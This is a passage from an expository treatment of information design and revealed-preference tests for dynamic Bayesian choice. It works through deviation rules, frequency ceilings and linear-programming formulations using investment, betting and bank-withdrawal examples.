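With finitely many states, actions and periods, the trade-off consists of straight pieces, so harm is proportional to improvement when both are small. De Oliveira and Lamba's *polyhedral switching lemma* generalizes this argument. The lemma applies to a function f(v, z) that is linear, up to a constant, in each variable separately. Finitely many linear inequalities, strict or weak, define the possible values of v. The possible values of z form a *polytope*, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. If for every v there is a z that makes f positive, then a single z makes f positive for every v. In Theorem 1, v is the joint distribution γ, z is the deviation rule and f is the gain. The lemma allows strict inequalities, so it covers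 the condition γ(a) > 0.

Its proof also shows where the dominating rule comes from. Every deviation rule is equivalent to a lottery over the finitely many deterministic rules D₁, …, D_J. If no triple rationalizes a, no γ satisfies both γ(a) > 0 and G(D_j, γ) ≤ 0 for every j. Theodore Motzkin proved in 1936 that if finitely many linear inequalities have no common solution, some weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights, is a contradiction. At least one of the inequalities G(D_j, γ) ≤ 0 must have positive weight, because the others have a common solution. Rescaling the weights on the inequalities G(D_j, γ) ≤ 0 to add up to one gives the probabilities of a lottery over D₁, …, D_J, and this lottery is the dominating rule.

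The firm's original problem shows how this works. At δ = 0.7, a designer cannot induce waiting, but neither "bet on x instead" nor "bet on y instead" is enough to prove it. These are the changes in payoff for each sequence and state:

| Instead of waiting | wx, state X | wx, state Y | wy, state X | wy, state Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on x | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| Bet on y | −0.5 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
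| Even lottery | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

For any distribution in which the firm sometimes waits, at least one of the two simple rules has a positive gain, but which one depends on the distribution. If the firm waits only when it will choose y in state Y, for example, betting on x instead would cost it 0.5 and betting on y would gain it 1.5. Obedience requires that neither rule have a positive gain:

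1.5 γ(wx, X) + 0.9 γ(wx, Y) + 2.9 γ(wy, X) − 0.5 γ(wy, Y) ≤ 0

−0.5 γ(wx, X) + 2.9 γ(wx, Y) + 0.9 γ(wy, X) + 1.5 γ(wy, Y) ≤ 0

Half of the upper inequality plus half of the lower one gives

0.5 γ(wx, X) + 1.9 γ(wx, Y) + 1.9 γ(wy, X) + 0.5 γ(wy, Y) ≤ 0.

Probabilities cannot be negative, so all four must be zero, and the firm never waits. The weights of one half are the probabilities in the even lottery.

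In larger problems a linear program can find the weights. Different sequences may need different rules, but a lottery that gives each of those rules positive probability dominates all the truly dominated sequences at once.

### Why checking each stage separately fails

It is tempting to avoid whole sequences and check one action at a time. One would ask whether the agent could ever choose the first action, then whether she could ever choose the second after it, and so on. De Oliveira and Lamba's draft shows how this can go wrong, using one version of the problem in which the agent chooses left or right twice:

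| | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No information can make the agent go left and then right, even though each action passes the check at its own stage. She could start with left, because if she is certain of state 1, "left, left" yields 3 and no other sequence yields more. Once she has gone left, she could also choose right. That yields 1 in either state, while a second left yields 3 in state 1 and 0 in the other, so right is better if she gives state 1 a probability below one third.

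The dominating rule is the adapted one described earlier, which replaces "left, left" with "right, right", and "left, right" with "right, left". Replacing "left, right" raises the payoff from 1 to 2 in each state. Replacing "left, left" leaves the payoff unchanged in state 1 and raises it by 1 in state 2.

The same numbers show why the beliefs are inconsistent. An agent who starts with left could have followed the rule instead, and she would have gained in every case except "left, left" in state 1. So she is willing to start with left only if she is certain that the state is 1 and that she will go left again. To choose right later, she would have to give state 2 a probability of at least two thirds, but updating by Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The CEO could change her mind because she was willing to start the project while still giving the bad state some probability.

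Checking stage by stage can still safely rule sequences out. Suppose the remaining actions are truly dominated in the smaller problem the agent faces after her earlier actions. Then a rule that keeps the earlier actions and applies the dominating rule to the rest dominates the whole sequence. But a sequence may be impossible even when each of its parts is possible.

Myerson's test for *codominated actions* also applies one stage at a time. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe these as actions that no belief consistent with the player's own information can motivate, when the player presumes that others will avoid codominated actions in the future. In the left-right problem no action is codominated, because certainty of state 1 can motivate the first left and certainty of state 2 can motivate right after it. Codominance can therefore prove that a sequence is impossible, but a sequence with no codominated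 actions may still be impossible. Myerson's method still gives the right answer here because, after deleting codominated actions, it imposes the obedience constraints, which exclude "left, right".

De Oliveira and Lamba think it reasonable to conjecture that codominance would eliminate every truly dominated sequence if no two sequences had the same payoff in the same state, though they note that many applications violate this condition. The left-right problem does, because "left, left" and "right, right" both have a payoff of 3 in state 1. If the payoff of "right, right" there were 3.1, starting with left would never be optimal, so it would be codominated. If the payoff of "right, right" were 2.9, a designer could induce "left, right". Suppose the agent is 95% sure of state 1 and will learn the state before her second choice. Her expected payoff is then 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9 if she starts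 with left and 0.95 × 2.9 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.855 if she starts with right. She therefore starts with left, then goes right if she learns that the state is 2.

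## How often a sequence can be induced

In the last version of the left-right problem, the agent went left and then right 5% of the time. Theorem 1 applies equally whether that figure is 5% or 95%. But a designer will usually want to know how high she can make that probability, and an observer with records of many agents will want to know whether some sequence occurs too often for all of them to be Bayesians. De Oliveira and Lamba answer these questions with two more theorems, one for an observer who sees choices and states and one for an observer who sees only choices. Neither theorem fixes the prior, so an upper limit on a frequency here is the most that any combination of prior and information structure can achieve.

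### When the observer also sees the states

Suppose the observer has a file on each of many CEOs, listing her choices and the market conditions she faced. The files give him a joint distribution γ of sequences and states, like the six cells of the earlier table. This distribution is *dominated on average* if some deviation rule D has a positive average gain, G(D, γ) > 0. By Theorem 2, a joint distribution can be rationalized if and only if it is not dominated on average.

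Theorem 2 follows from the obedience principle. Since γ fixes both the prior and the recommendations, the observer has only one scheme to test for obedience. Unlike the proof of Theorem 1, this proof does not require swapping the order of "for every" and "there is".

Economists call a joint distribution that passes this test a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Bergemann and Morris developed for games. With one agent, the term means only that she cannot gain by disobeying recommendations that may be correlated with the state. For a one-period problem, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, write the condition as

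Σ γ(a, ω) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and a′,

where the sum runs over the states. An agent who has heard the recommendation a, but does not know the state, must not prefer a′. In one period she can consider each recommendation separately. Over several periods she has to respond to "invest" before she knows what the next recommendation will be, so the condition has to cover whole deviation rules instead of pairs of actions.

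Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, work through a one-period case. A bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves her money there gets y if the bank is solvent, where y lies between 0 and 1, and −1 if it is insolvent. If she withdraws, she gets 0. Let r be her probability of withdrawing from a solvent bank and R her probability of withdrawing from an insolvent one. She is willing to follow advice to stay if (1 − r)y ≥ 1 − R, or

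R ≥ 1 − y + yr.

With y = 0.9, a regulator who wants to prevent withdrawals can eliminate them at solvent banks and cut them to 10% at insolvent ones, for an overall rate of 5%. He can do less if the depositor has her own source of information. If she has already seen a signal that is correct with probability 0.7, and the regulator knows which signal she saw, the formula gives a minimum withdrawal rate of 43% at insolvent banks. The ceilings in the rest of this section apply when the designer controls everything the agent learns, so they may be too high for an agent who has other sources.

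### When the observer sees only choices

States are often hard to observe. In an example from Doval and colleagues, an analyst knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how often she grants it to defendants who will reoffend. In the CEO's case, such an analyst would have only the bottom row of the table.

To reject a bottom row, the observer has to reject every way of filling in the cells that adds up to it. Theorem 3 is that he can always do this with one deviation rule. Write γ(a) for the total frequency of the sequence a. For each sequence, find the state in which the rule D does least well, then average these worst cases using the observed frequencies. The distribution is *intermediately dominated* if some rule makes this average positive:

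Σ γ(a) min_ω [u(D(a), ω) − u(a, ω)] > 0.

A distribution of sequences cannot be rationalized exactly when it is intermediately dominated.

One direction is easy to prove. If the average is positive even when every sequence occurs in its worst state, it is positive however the observer fills in the cells. The agent could therefore always have gained by following D.

For the other direction, suppose that every way of filling in the cells is dominated on average, perhaps by a different rule each time. As before, a critic picks the rule and an opponent picks the cells. De Oliveira and Lamba apply their switching lemma again, but the ordinary min-max theorem would be enough here because, with the column totals fixed, no sequence's probability can shrink towards zero and the opponent's set of choices contains all its limits. Either result gives a single rule with a positive gain against every table.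 This rule's gain is smallest against the table that puts the whole of each column in the row where the rule does worst, and that gain is the sum above.

The opponent can do this only because the prior is not fixed, so he can put one column entirely in the good row and another entirely in the bad row, whatever the resulting row totals. Fixing the prior would restrict him, so it can lower a ceiling but cannot raise it.

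In a one-period problem with a free prior, whether a mixture of actions can be induced depends only on which actions it contains. If each action is best at some belief, the prior can be set to the average of those beliefs, weighted by the actions' frequencies in the mixture, and the designer can then send the agent to the beliefs with those frequencies. The 5% floor on withdrawals comes entirely from the even prior, since a depositor who started out confident enough in the bank would never withdraw. With several periods, frequencies matter even when the prior is free, because the agent must be willing to take an early action before she knows which sequence she will follow.

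### Minimum or average

The three tests combine the same payoff changes, u(D(b), ω) − u(b, ω), in different ways:

| Kind of dominance | Condition on the rule D | Across sequences | Across states |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dominance of a | min_b min_ω [u(D(b), ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0, with a strict gain for a in every state | Minimum | Minimum |
| Intermediate dominance | Σ_b γ(b) min_ω [u(D(b), ω) − u(b, ω)] > 0 | Average | Minimum |
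| Dominance on average | Σ_b Σ_ω γ(b, ω) [u(D(b), ω) − u(b, ω)] > 0 | Average | Average |

When the observer knows how often each sequence occurs, an average over the sequences replaces the minimum. For example, the rule "never invest" raises the CEO's payoff by 1 in either state if she was going to invest and then pull back. If she was going to invest twice, the rule lowers her payoff by 2 in the good state and raises it by 2 in the bad one.

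The rule can lose 2, so it does not truly dominate any sequence. Suppose the observer learns that 40% of CEOs pulled back and 60% invested twice. In the worst case, all the double investments were made in good conditions and the rule's average gain is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so he still can't reject the hypothesis that the CEOs were Bayesians responding to information. If he then learns that half of the double investments were made in bad conditions, the gains and losses on those investments cancel. The average gain is then 0.4, and he can reject the hypothesis.

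A rule that truly dominates a sequence also intermediately dominates every distribution in which that sequence occurs. If a rule intermediately dominates a distribution, it dominates on average every joint distribution with the same totals. Richer data can therefore only add to the grounds for rejection, but they require assumptions about how the data arose, so de Oliveira and Lamba decline to rank their theorems.

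### How often the CEO can pull back

The ceiling is 0 for a truly dominated sequence and 1 for a sequence that is not even apparently dominated. The ceiling for "invest, then pull back" is between these values, and de Oliveira and Lamba find it by pairing one information structure with one deviation rule.

The information structure proves that two-thirds is possible. The prior is one half and the CEO learns nothing before the first round. Before the second round, she receives a good signal with probability 2/3 if the state is good, and never if it is bad. She continues if she receives it and pulls back otherwise:

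| | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Bad state | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

If she gets no good signal, her belief in the good state falls to (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Continuing is then worth 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−2) = −1, the same as pulling back, so she is willing to pull back. Starting is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0, the same as staying out, so she is also willing to start.

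With this prior, full disclosure after the first round would make the CEO pull back only half the time. The designer can make her pull back more often by withholding the good news about a third of the good projects. If the designer withheld it about more of them, the CEO would be too optimistic to pull back when she received no good signal.

The rule "never invest" proves that nothing above two-thirds is possible. Suppose a share γ of CEOs pull back and the rest invest twice. The rule's average worst-case gain is

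γ × 1 + (1 − γ) × (−2) = 3γ − 2,

which is positive when γ is above 2/3. If some CEOs stay out, fewer of them invest twice and the gain is larger still. (De Oliveira and Lamba's text also counts a share of exactly two-thirds as dominated, but there the gain is zero and the information structure above achieves it.)

The ceiling is a break-even condition. Each CEO who pulls back loses 1, and each one who invests twice earns at most 2. A CEO will start only if she expects at least to break even, so at least one must invest twice for every two who pull back.

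In this problem, Theorem 3 reduces to that inequality. Whenever it holds, a designer can generate the distribution by letting the CEO stay out only when the state is bad and telling her the state after the first round if she starts. Suppose that 50% of CEOs stay out, 35% pull back and 15% invest twice. The observer can reject this distribution because 35 is more than twice 15, even though 35% is far below the ceiling. A ceiling is the highest frequency one sequence can have when the other frequencies are as favourable as possible.

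The same reasoning applies if the good state returns v instead of 4. Investing twice then earns v − 2 in that state, and the ceiling is (v − 2)/(v − 1) for any v above 2. It is 1/2 when v = 3 and 8/9 when v = 10. The ceiling falls smoothly to zero as v falls to 2, and at v = 2 the sequence becomes truly dominated.

In the left-right problem, the maximum share is much lower. Suppose "right, right" has a payoff of 2.9 in state 1, and consider the rule that truly dominates "left, right" when that payoff is 3. By following this rule, the agent gains 1 in either state if she was going to go left and then right, and loses at most 0.1 if she was going to go left twice. The average worst-case gain is positive when the share of "left, right" exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so the share cannot be higher than that. It can reach 1/11 because an agent who gives state 1 a prior of 10/11, and will learn the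 state before her second choice, is just willing to start with left. The designer in the earlier example achieved 5%, which is more than half the maximum.

### Waiting and then choosing x

In the technology problem, a firm earns 5 for a correct bet and 3 for a wrong one, and waiting multiplies either payoff by δ. De Oliveira and Lamba show that the ceiling on wx, waiting and then betting on x, is

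3 − 2/δ for δ ≥ 4/5, and 0 for δ < 4/5.

To reach this ceiling, the designer starts from an even prior, says nothing before the first period, and later sends one of two signals. In state X she always sends "x". In state Y she sends "x" with probability α and "y" otherwise. Hearing "y" proves the state is Y, and hearing "x" leaves X at least as likely as Y, so the firm is willing to bet on the state that matches the signal.

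With full disclosure, waiting would be worth 5δ. False "x" signals occur with probability α/2 and each costs the firm 2δ, which brings the value down to 5δ − αδ. An immediate bet is worth 4, so the firm waits as long as

5δ − αδ ≥ 4, or α ≤ 5 − 4/δ.

At the largest permitted α, the probability of wx is 1/2 + α/2 = 3 − 2/δ. For δ = 0.9, α is 5/9 and the probability that the firm waits and then bets on x is 7/9.

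The upper bound needs a random deviation rule. Suppose a firm that was going to wait bets immediately instead, on x with probability λ and on y with probability 1 − λ. If it was going to follow wx, it gains 3 + 2λ − 5δ in state X and 5 − 2λ − 3δ in state Y. A higher λ improves one of these and worsens the other, so the worst case is best when they are equal. That happens at λ = (1 + δ)/2, where both are 4 − 4δ. If the firm was going to follow wy, the same rule gains 4 − 2δ in state X and only 4 − 6δ in state Y. The average worst-case gain is therefore

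(4 − 4δ) γ(wx) + (4 − 6δ) γ(wy).

The second coefficient is negative for these values of δ, so the sum is smallest when every firm that does not follow wx follows wy. Substituting γ(wy) = 1 − γ(wx) gives 4 − 6δ + 2δγ(wx), which is positive exactly when γ(wx) exceeds 3 − 2/δ. For δ = 0.9, the rule bets on x 95% of the time. It gains 0.4 on each wx and loses at most 1.4 on each wy, so it gains overall whenever wx makes up more than 7/9 of the total.

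The ceiling jumps from 0 just below δ = 4/5 to 1/2 at δ = 4/5, where the formula gives 3 − 2.5, whereas the CEO's ceiling rises smoothly from zero as her project improves. An immediate bet is worth at least 4 at any belief, and exactly 4 only at a belief of one half. Waiting is never worth more than 5δ, which is 4 when δ = 4/5. So at the threshold the firm will wait only if it starts from an even prior and expects to learn the state for certain, in which case it bets on x half the time. If δ is any lower, waiting is always worth less than 4, so the firm never waits.

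All of this concerns one sequence, so De Oliveira and Lamba's introduction is imprecise in describing 3 − 2/δ as the largest fraction of agents who can wait. Full disclosure in the second period makes every firm with an even prior wait once δ reaches 4/5, as the earlier example showed.

When the designer can choose the prior, the ceiling on how often a first action can be induced is always 0 or 1. If some first signal makes the firm wait, the designer can use the belief after that signal as the prior, send no first signal and continue as before, and the firm will wait every time. Ceilings strictly between 0 and 1 arise only for longer sequences, because the agent takes the first action partly for the sake of sequences she may not end up following.

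### Mixing feasible distributions

By symmetry, wy has the same maximum share as wx, which is 7/9 at δ = 0.9, though both can't reach it at once. If a designer privately tosses a coin to choose between the scheme that favours x and its mirror image, every firm still waits, and she can set the share of wx anywhere from 2/9 to 7/9 by adjusting the coin's odds.

Such mixtures are always possible because the sets of distributions in Theorems 2 and 3 are *convex*, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. For joint distributions, this follows because the gain is linear in γ. For distributions of sequences alone, we can average the joint distributions that induce them. The result passes the obedience test, and its column totals are the average of the original totals. If the joint distributions have different priors, the mixture has the average prior, which is allowed as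 long as the prior is free.

The feasible distributions of the CEO's choices form a triangle. At one corner she always stays out, at another she always invests twice, and at the third she pulls back with probability 2/3 and invests twice with probability 1/3. Every other feasible distribution is a mixture of these three, so she can pull back with any probability from 0 to 2/3.

Convexity also makes the theorems more useful to an observer, who can rarely be sure that everyone in the data had the same information. If different groups of CEOs read different market studies, each group's choices have a feasible distribution. The distribution for the whole population is a weighted average of these, so by convexity it is also feasible. Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, use this property for one-period choices. They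 let information sources differ arbitrarily across decision makers and can still use linear programming to check whether the observed choice frequencies fit the model. They apply this to voters in the 2017 British general election, some of whom presumably knew much more about the candidates than others.

### From probabilities to shares of a population

The theorems are about the probability that a person makes a given sequence of choices, but an observer has data on the share of a population that makes it. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, point out that researchers can seldom estimate choice probabilities from one person, who would have to face the same problem many times. Researchers instead average over similar people, which treats them as having the same preferences and source of information, even if each receives a different signal.

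The signals must also be independent across people. Otherwise, the observed share choosing a sequence can exceed its ceiling even when everyone behaves optimally. In an example from De Oliveira and Lamba, every CEO faces the same market and reads the same public news, which is good before the first round and bad before the second. All of them invest and then pull back, so the observer finds a share of 100% for a sequence whose ceiling is two-thirds.

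This is consistent with the ceiling, which applies to the frequency across many separate markets. The whole population amounts to a single draw from the distribution. If the market study from the first example were public and every CEO in a market read it, the observer would see everyone pull back in 10% of markets, everyone invest twice in 40% and everyone stay out in 50%.

For private signals to solve the problem, the CEOs' states also have to vary independently. If all the CEOs share one market, the scheme that reaches two-thirds never sends anyone the good signal when that market is bad, so they all pull back, even if the designer draws each signal separately.

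They also have to occur about as often as the agents expect. In the contractor example, if only 10% of markets are good but CEOs still believe that 40% are, the contractor's promise makes all the CEOs start, and 90% pull back. A share above two-thirds is therefore evidence against the assumptions as a whole, and an observer who suspects common shocks or widespread over-optimism should doubt the assumptions that rule these out before he doubts Bayes' rule.

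Without independence, the observer can still apply Theorem 1, since a truly dominated sequence should not appear in the data however the signals are related. Shared information also has testable consequences. Deb and Renou consider two employers who read the same applications and want to interview only productive applicants. If each has a fixed threshold for how promising an applicant must look, one employer cannot interview Ann and reject Beth while the other does the reverse. The first employer's threshold would have to be lower than the second's to explain the decisions about Ann, but higher to explain those about Beth. The observer can apply this test without knowing the thresholds, whereas every ceiling in this section depends on knowing the agent's payoffs.

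## Computing what is feasible, with a free or a fixed prior

De Oliveira and Lamba found the ceilings on pulling back and on waiting by guessing an information structure and a deviation rule that led to the same number. Guessing works when there are three or four sequences. For larger problems, one can use their result that each of their three tests is equivalent to a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software can solve linear programs with many thousands of variables.

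### Searching over deviation rules

A deviation rule is a table of numbers D(b | a), one for each pair of sequences. The numbers cannot be negative, they must add up to one for each intended sequence a, and they must satisfy the adaptedness equations. These conditions are linear and no entry can exceed one, so the set of deviation rules is a polytope, and its corners are the deterministic rules. With three periods and two actions in each, there are 16,384 corners, but 8 × 8 = 64 numbers are enough to describe any rule, random or not.

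Write G(D, a, ω) for the agent's gain from following D when she intended the sequence a and the state is ω:

G(D, a, ω) = Σ D(b | a) [u(b, ω) − u(a, ω)],

where the sum runs over all replacements b. The three programs choose D, and sometimes auxiliary numbers k, as follows:

| Behaviour to test | Maximise | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution γ(a, ω) | Σ γ(a, ω) G(D, a, ω) | D is a deviation rule |
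| Distribution of sequences γ(a) | Σ γ(a) k(a) | D is a deviation rule; k(a) ≤ G(D, a, ω) for every a and ω |
| Single sequence a | k | D is a deviation rule; k ≤ G(D, a, ω) for every ω; G(D, b, ω) ≥ 0 for every b and ω |

The k's are there because a minimum over states is not linear. Maximising raises each k until it equals the smallest gain across states, which is the worst case the theorems require.

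The maximum is never negative, because the rule "always obey" gains zero. If the maximum is positive, the behaviour cannot be rationalized, and the D that achieves it is a dominating rule. If the maximum is zero, some prior and information structure can generate the behaviour.

For the firm that can wait before betting on a technology, with δ = 0.7, the third program for the sequence wx has a maximum of 1. The best rule bets at once, on x with probability 3/4 and on y with probability 1/4. The even lottery discussed earlier also dominates wx, but it guarantees a gain of only 0.5. Betting on x more than three-quarters of the time would harm a firm that was going to follow wy in state Y. If 70% of the CEOs pull back and 30% invest twice, the second program has a maximum of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, which the rule "never invest" achieves.

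When the maximum is zero, the solution also provides an explanation of the behaviour. The software produces a multiplier for each inequality, which measures how much the maximum would rise if that inequality were slightly looser. In the second program, the multipliers form a table of cells γ(a, ω) with the right column totals, and by the duality theorem of linear programming this table passes the obedience test whenever the maximum is zero. The multipliers in the third program also form a table that passes the test, after rescaling. For "invest, then pull back", one set of multipliers is 1 on pulling back in the bad state and 1/2 on investing twice in the good state. Dividing both by their sum, 1.5, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. These describe a CEO with a prior of 1/3 who hears nothing before the first round and learns the state after it.

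### The designer's program

A designer has the opposite aim. She wants to choose γ herself, and the deviation rules limit what she can choose. To make a target sequence a* as likely as possible, she solves

maximise Σ γ(a*, ω) over all joint distributions γ,

subject to G(D, γ) ≤ 0 for every deterministic deviation rule D.

As before, random rules add nothing. If she cares about several sequences, or also about the state, she can use any weighted sum of the cells as the objective, and the program is no harder to solve.

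With many periods, there are too many deterministic rules to list, but the designer can put the agent's planning problem into the program instead. For each list of recommendations the agent may have heard and each list of actions she may have taken, the program needs one variable for the most she can still earn, weighted by the probability of those recommendations. This variable must be at least as large as the value of every action open to her. At the start, the total must not exceed what she earns by obeying. With three periods and two actions, 85 such inequalities replace all 16,384 rules.

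So far the designer can choose any prior that suits her. De Oliveira and Lamba interpret this as a designer who controls the distribution of states as well as the information. A contractor can decide what a CEO learns about the market but cannot decide how often markets are good. The usual design problem therefore adds one equation for each state,

Σ γ(a, ω) = p(ω),

where the sum runs over all sequences a. These equations fix the row totals of the table. They are linear too, so the problem remains a linear program.

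### How often the CEO pulls back at each prior

De Oliveira and Lamba's paper solves the investment example only with a free prior. The fixed-prior answer is a new calculation, but it needs nothing beyond the obedience inequalities. Let g be the prior probability of the good state, and name the six cells of the table:

| | Not invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
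| Good state | N_G | P_G | T_G | g |
| Bad state | N_B | P_B | T_B | 1 − g |

Of the fifteen deterministic rules, three matter:

- "Continue instead of pulling back" gains 3 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, so obedience requires 3P_G ≤ P_B.
- "Never invest" requires P_G + P_B + 2T_B ≤ 2T_G.
- "Invest twice instead of staying out" requires N_G ≤ N_B.

The other rules always lose, combine these, or impose a weaker condition. De Oliveira and Lamba also count three relevant rules in this example.

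Let P = P_G + P_B be the probability of investing and then pulling back. The inequalities limit it in three ways. By the "never invest" condition, P is at most 2T_G, and T_G cannot exceed g, so P ≤ 2g. The same condition means that T_G is at least P/2. Since P and T_G together cannot exceed one, P ≤ 2/3. Finally, P_B is at most 1 − g and P_G is at most a third of P_B, so P ≤ 4(1 − g)/3. The lowest of these limits applies, and in each range some disclosure policy reaches it:

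| Prior g | Highest P | Before the first round | After the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 2g | If the state is bad, say so with probability (1 − 3g)/(1 − g) | Reveal the state |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 | Say nothing | If the state is good, say so with probability 1/(3g) |
| Above 1/2 | 4(1 − g)/3 | Say nothing | If the state is good, say so with probability (4g − 1)/(3g) |

Otherwise the designer stays silent, and the CEO who hears nothing after the first round pulls back.

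At a low prior, the CEO is too pessimistic to start even with a promise of full disclosure, so the designer must give some CEOs bad news at once to make the others more optimistic. With g = 0.2, the designer warns half of the CEOs in bad markets. A CEO who hears no warning then believes the market is good with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, which is just high enough for the promise to make her start. The overall probability that the CEO pulls back is 0.4. This first signal works like the prosecutor's investigation.

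In the middle range, the designer needs no warning and hides some good news instead. When the CEO's prior is 0.4 and the contractor announces good news in only five-sixths of good markets, she pulls back with probability two-thirds, up from three-fifths under full disclosure. He can't hide more, because the CEO would then expect to lose by starting.

When g is above one half, starting is attractive enough to the CEO, and the problem is to get her to pull back. The designer hides just enough good news that silence leaves her with a belief of 1/4 that the market is good, the highest at which she will pull back. With g = 0.8, she pulls back about 27% of the time, against 20% with full disclosure. This probability falls to zero as g approaches one, because at least three quarters of silences must come from bad markets, which become rare.

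The designer can therefore reach the two-thirds ceiling from the free-prior problem at any prior between 1/3 and 1/2, but at no others. The curve rises in a straight line, stays flat and then falls in a straight line, so a line between any two of its points never lies above it. The designer's maximum has this property in every such problem, because otherwise she could improve on it by first sending a signal that moves the agent's belief to one of two other priors, and then using the best policy for that prior.

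### Testing a distribution when the prior is fixed

A designer may instead want to know whether she can produce a particular distribution of sequences at her prior. The prior fixes the row totals of the table and the distribution fixes the column totals, but there are usually many ways to fill in the cells. She can produce the distribution if at least one way of filling them in passes the obedience test.

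If none does, the switching lemma provides one rule that gains against all of them, as it did in Theorem 3. So a distribution is infeasible at the prior p exactly when some deviation rule D satisfies

min Σ γ(a, ω) G(D, a, ω) > 0,

where the minimum is over all tables with the given row and column totals.

Unlike in Theorem 3, the opponent who fills in the table may run out of the state where the rule does worst. Suppose that half of the CEOs pull back, the other half invest twice, and the prior is 0.3. With a free prior this distribution is feasible, since no more CEOs pull back than invest twice. Now consider the rule "never invest". It does worst if all the good markets belong to CEOs who invest twice, but good markets make up only 30% of the total, so the remaining 20% who invest twice must be in bad ones. The average gain is then

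0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.3,

and it is larger for any other table. The designer cannot produce this distribution, although 50% is below the 60% ceiling on pulling back at this prior. She could do so if at least 20% of the CEOs stayed out and the other 30% invested twice.

Finding the worst table for a given rule is an *optimal transport* problem. In its original form, such a problem asks for the cheapest way to ship goods from factories with fixed outputs to shops with fixed orders. Here the sequences are the factories, the states are the shops, and the cost of each route is G(D, a, ω). Transport problems have a well-known dual in terms of prices, which turns the whole test into one program:

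maximise Σ γ(a) k(a) + Σ p(ω) m(ω),

subject to k(a) + m(ω) ≤ G(D, a, ω) for every a and ω, with D a deviation rule.

The fixed-prior program differs from the free-prior program only in having a variable m(ω) for each state. If all these variables are zero, the two programs coincide. A positive maximum again proves that the distribution is infeasible.

De Oliveira and Lamba say they prove a fixed-prior result along the lines of Theorem 3 in a companion paper, *Dynamic information design via deviation rules*. That paper does not seem to be publicly available. RePEc's index page of de Oliveira's research lists *Rationalizing dynamic choices* but not the companion paper. The derivation above uses only their switching lemma, so it does not depend on the companion paper, though their statement of the result may look different.

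### The same question with one period

Published answers exist for a single choice. Doval and Eilat (2023), in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, describe the table-filling problem as optimal transport with obedience constraints. They note that John Rehbeck's work of the same year also characterises the possible choice frequencies as those for which no suitable deviation exists, where the deviation may be random.

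Their own test uses beliefs instead. For each action, it takes the lowest probability of a given state at which the action is still optimal. The average of these minimum probabilities, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, cannot exceed the prior probability of the state, because her beliefs must average to the prior. Applying the same reasoning to the difference in payoff between each pair of actions gives a second set of inequalities.

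The calculation is short for the depositor from the previous section. With y = 0.9, the lowest probability of solvency at which she leaves her money in the bank is 1/1.9, and the lowest at which she withdraws it is 0. If she stays with frequency s, the average minimum is s/1.9. This cannot exceed the prior of one half, so s is at most 0.95, and she must withdraw at least 5% of the time, which is the floor the regulator faced.

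Doval and Eilat stated that these two sets of inequalities are sufficient for any finite number of states. The later version by Doval and colleagues makes a weaker claim. It proves that finitely many linear inequalities always suffice, but gives them explicitly only when there are at most three states or the payoffs have a special form. In other cases, violating the original inequalities still rules out a distribution.

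The belief test does not work for several periods. "Invest, then pull back" is not optimal at any single belief, so there is no minimum probability to put into the average, and the test would wrongly reject every distribution that includes that sequence. A deviation rule avoids this problem because it treats the agent as arriving at the sequence step by step.

Doval and colleagues also use their inequalities to find every prior that could explain a fixed distribution of actions. The same method works for the CEOs in the original example, of whom 50% stayed out, 10% pulled back and 40% invested twice. By the three obedience inequalities, the good state can account for at most half of those who stayed out, a quarter of those who pulled back and all of those who invested twice. The prior is therefore at most 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.4 = 0.675. The prior is lowest when the good state accounts for none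 of the first two groups, but "never invest" still requires T_G to be at least 0.225. Any prior from 0.225 to 0.675 is possible.

### Shrinking the search

These programs are easy to write down but can become very large. With two actions in each of ten periods, there are 1,024 sequences, and a deviation rule has more than a million entries. In the 2019 draft of their paper, de Oliveira and Lamba prove several results that narrow the search for a rule that truly dominates a sequence.

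One approach is to work backwards. The observer fixes every action except the last and discards any last action that is strictly dominated in the remaining one-period problem. He then fixes all but the last two actions and looks for truly dominated pairs among the survivors, and so on. He never needs a discarded sequence to replace another one. But the final step covers every period and can be almost as hard as starting from scratch. The left-right problem shows that he cannot skip it.

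A stronger result is that if a sequence is truly dominated, some dominating rule removes a single branch of the decision tree. For some opening stretch of the sequence, possibly all of it, this rule replaces every sequence that begins that way with ones that do not, and leaves all other sequences unchanged.

Only two such rules apply to "invest, then pull back". The first removes every sequence that begins with "invest", which leaves only "not invest". The second removes only "invest, then pull back". It has to leave "invest twice" alone, so it cannot change the first investment, and the CEO continues instead of pulling back. The first rule loses 2 if the CEO would have invested twice in the good state, and the second loses 1 if she would have pulled back in the bad state. Neither rule dominates the sequence, so it can be rationalized, and there is no need to consider mixtures of all fifteen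 rules.

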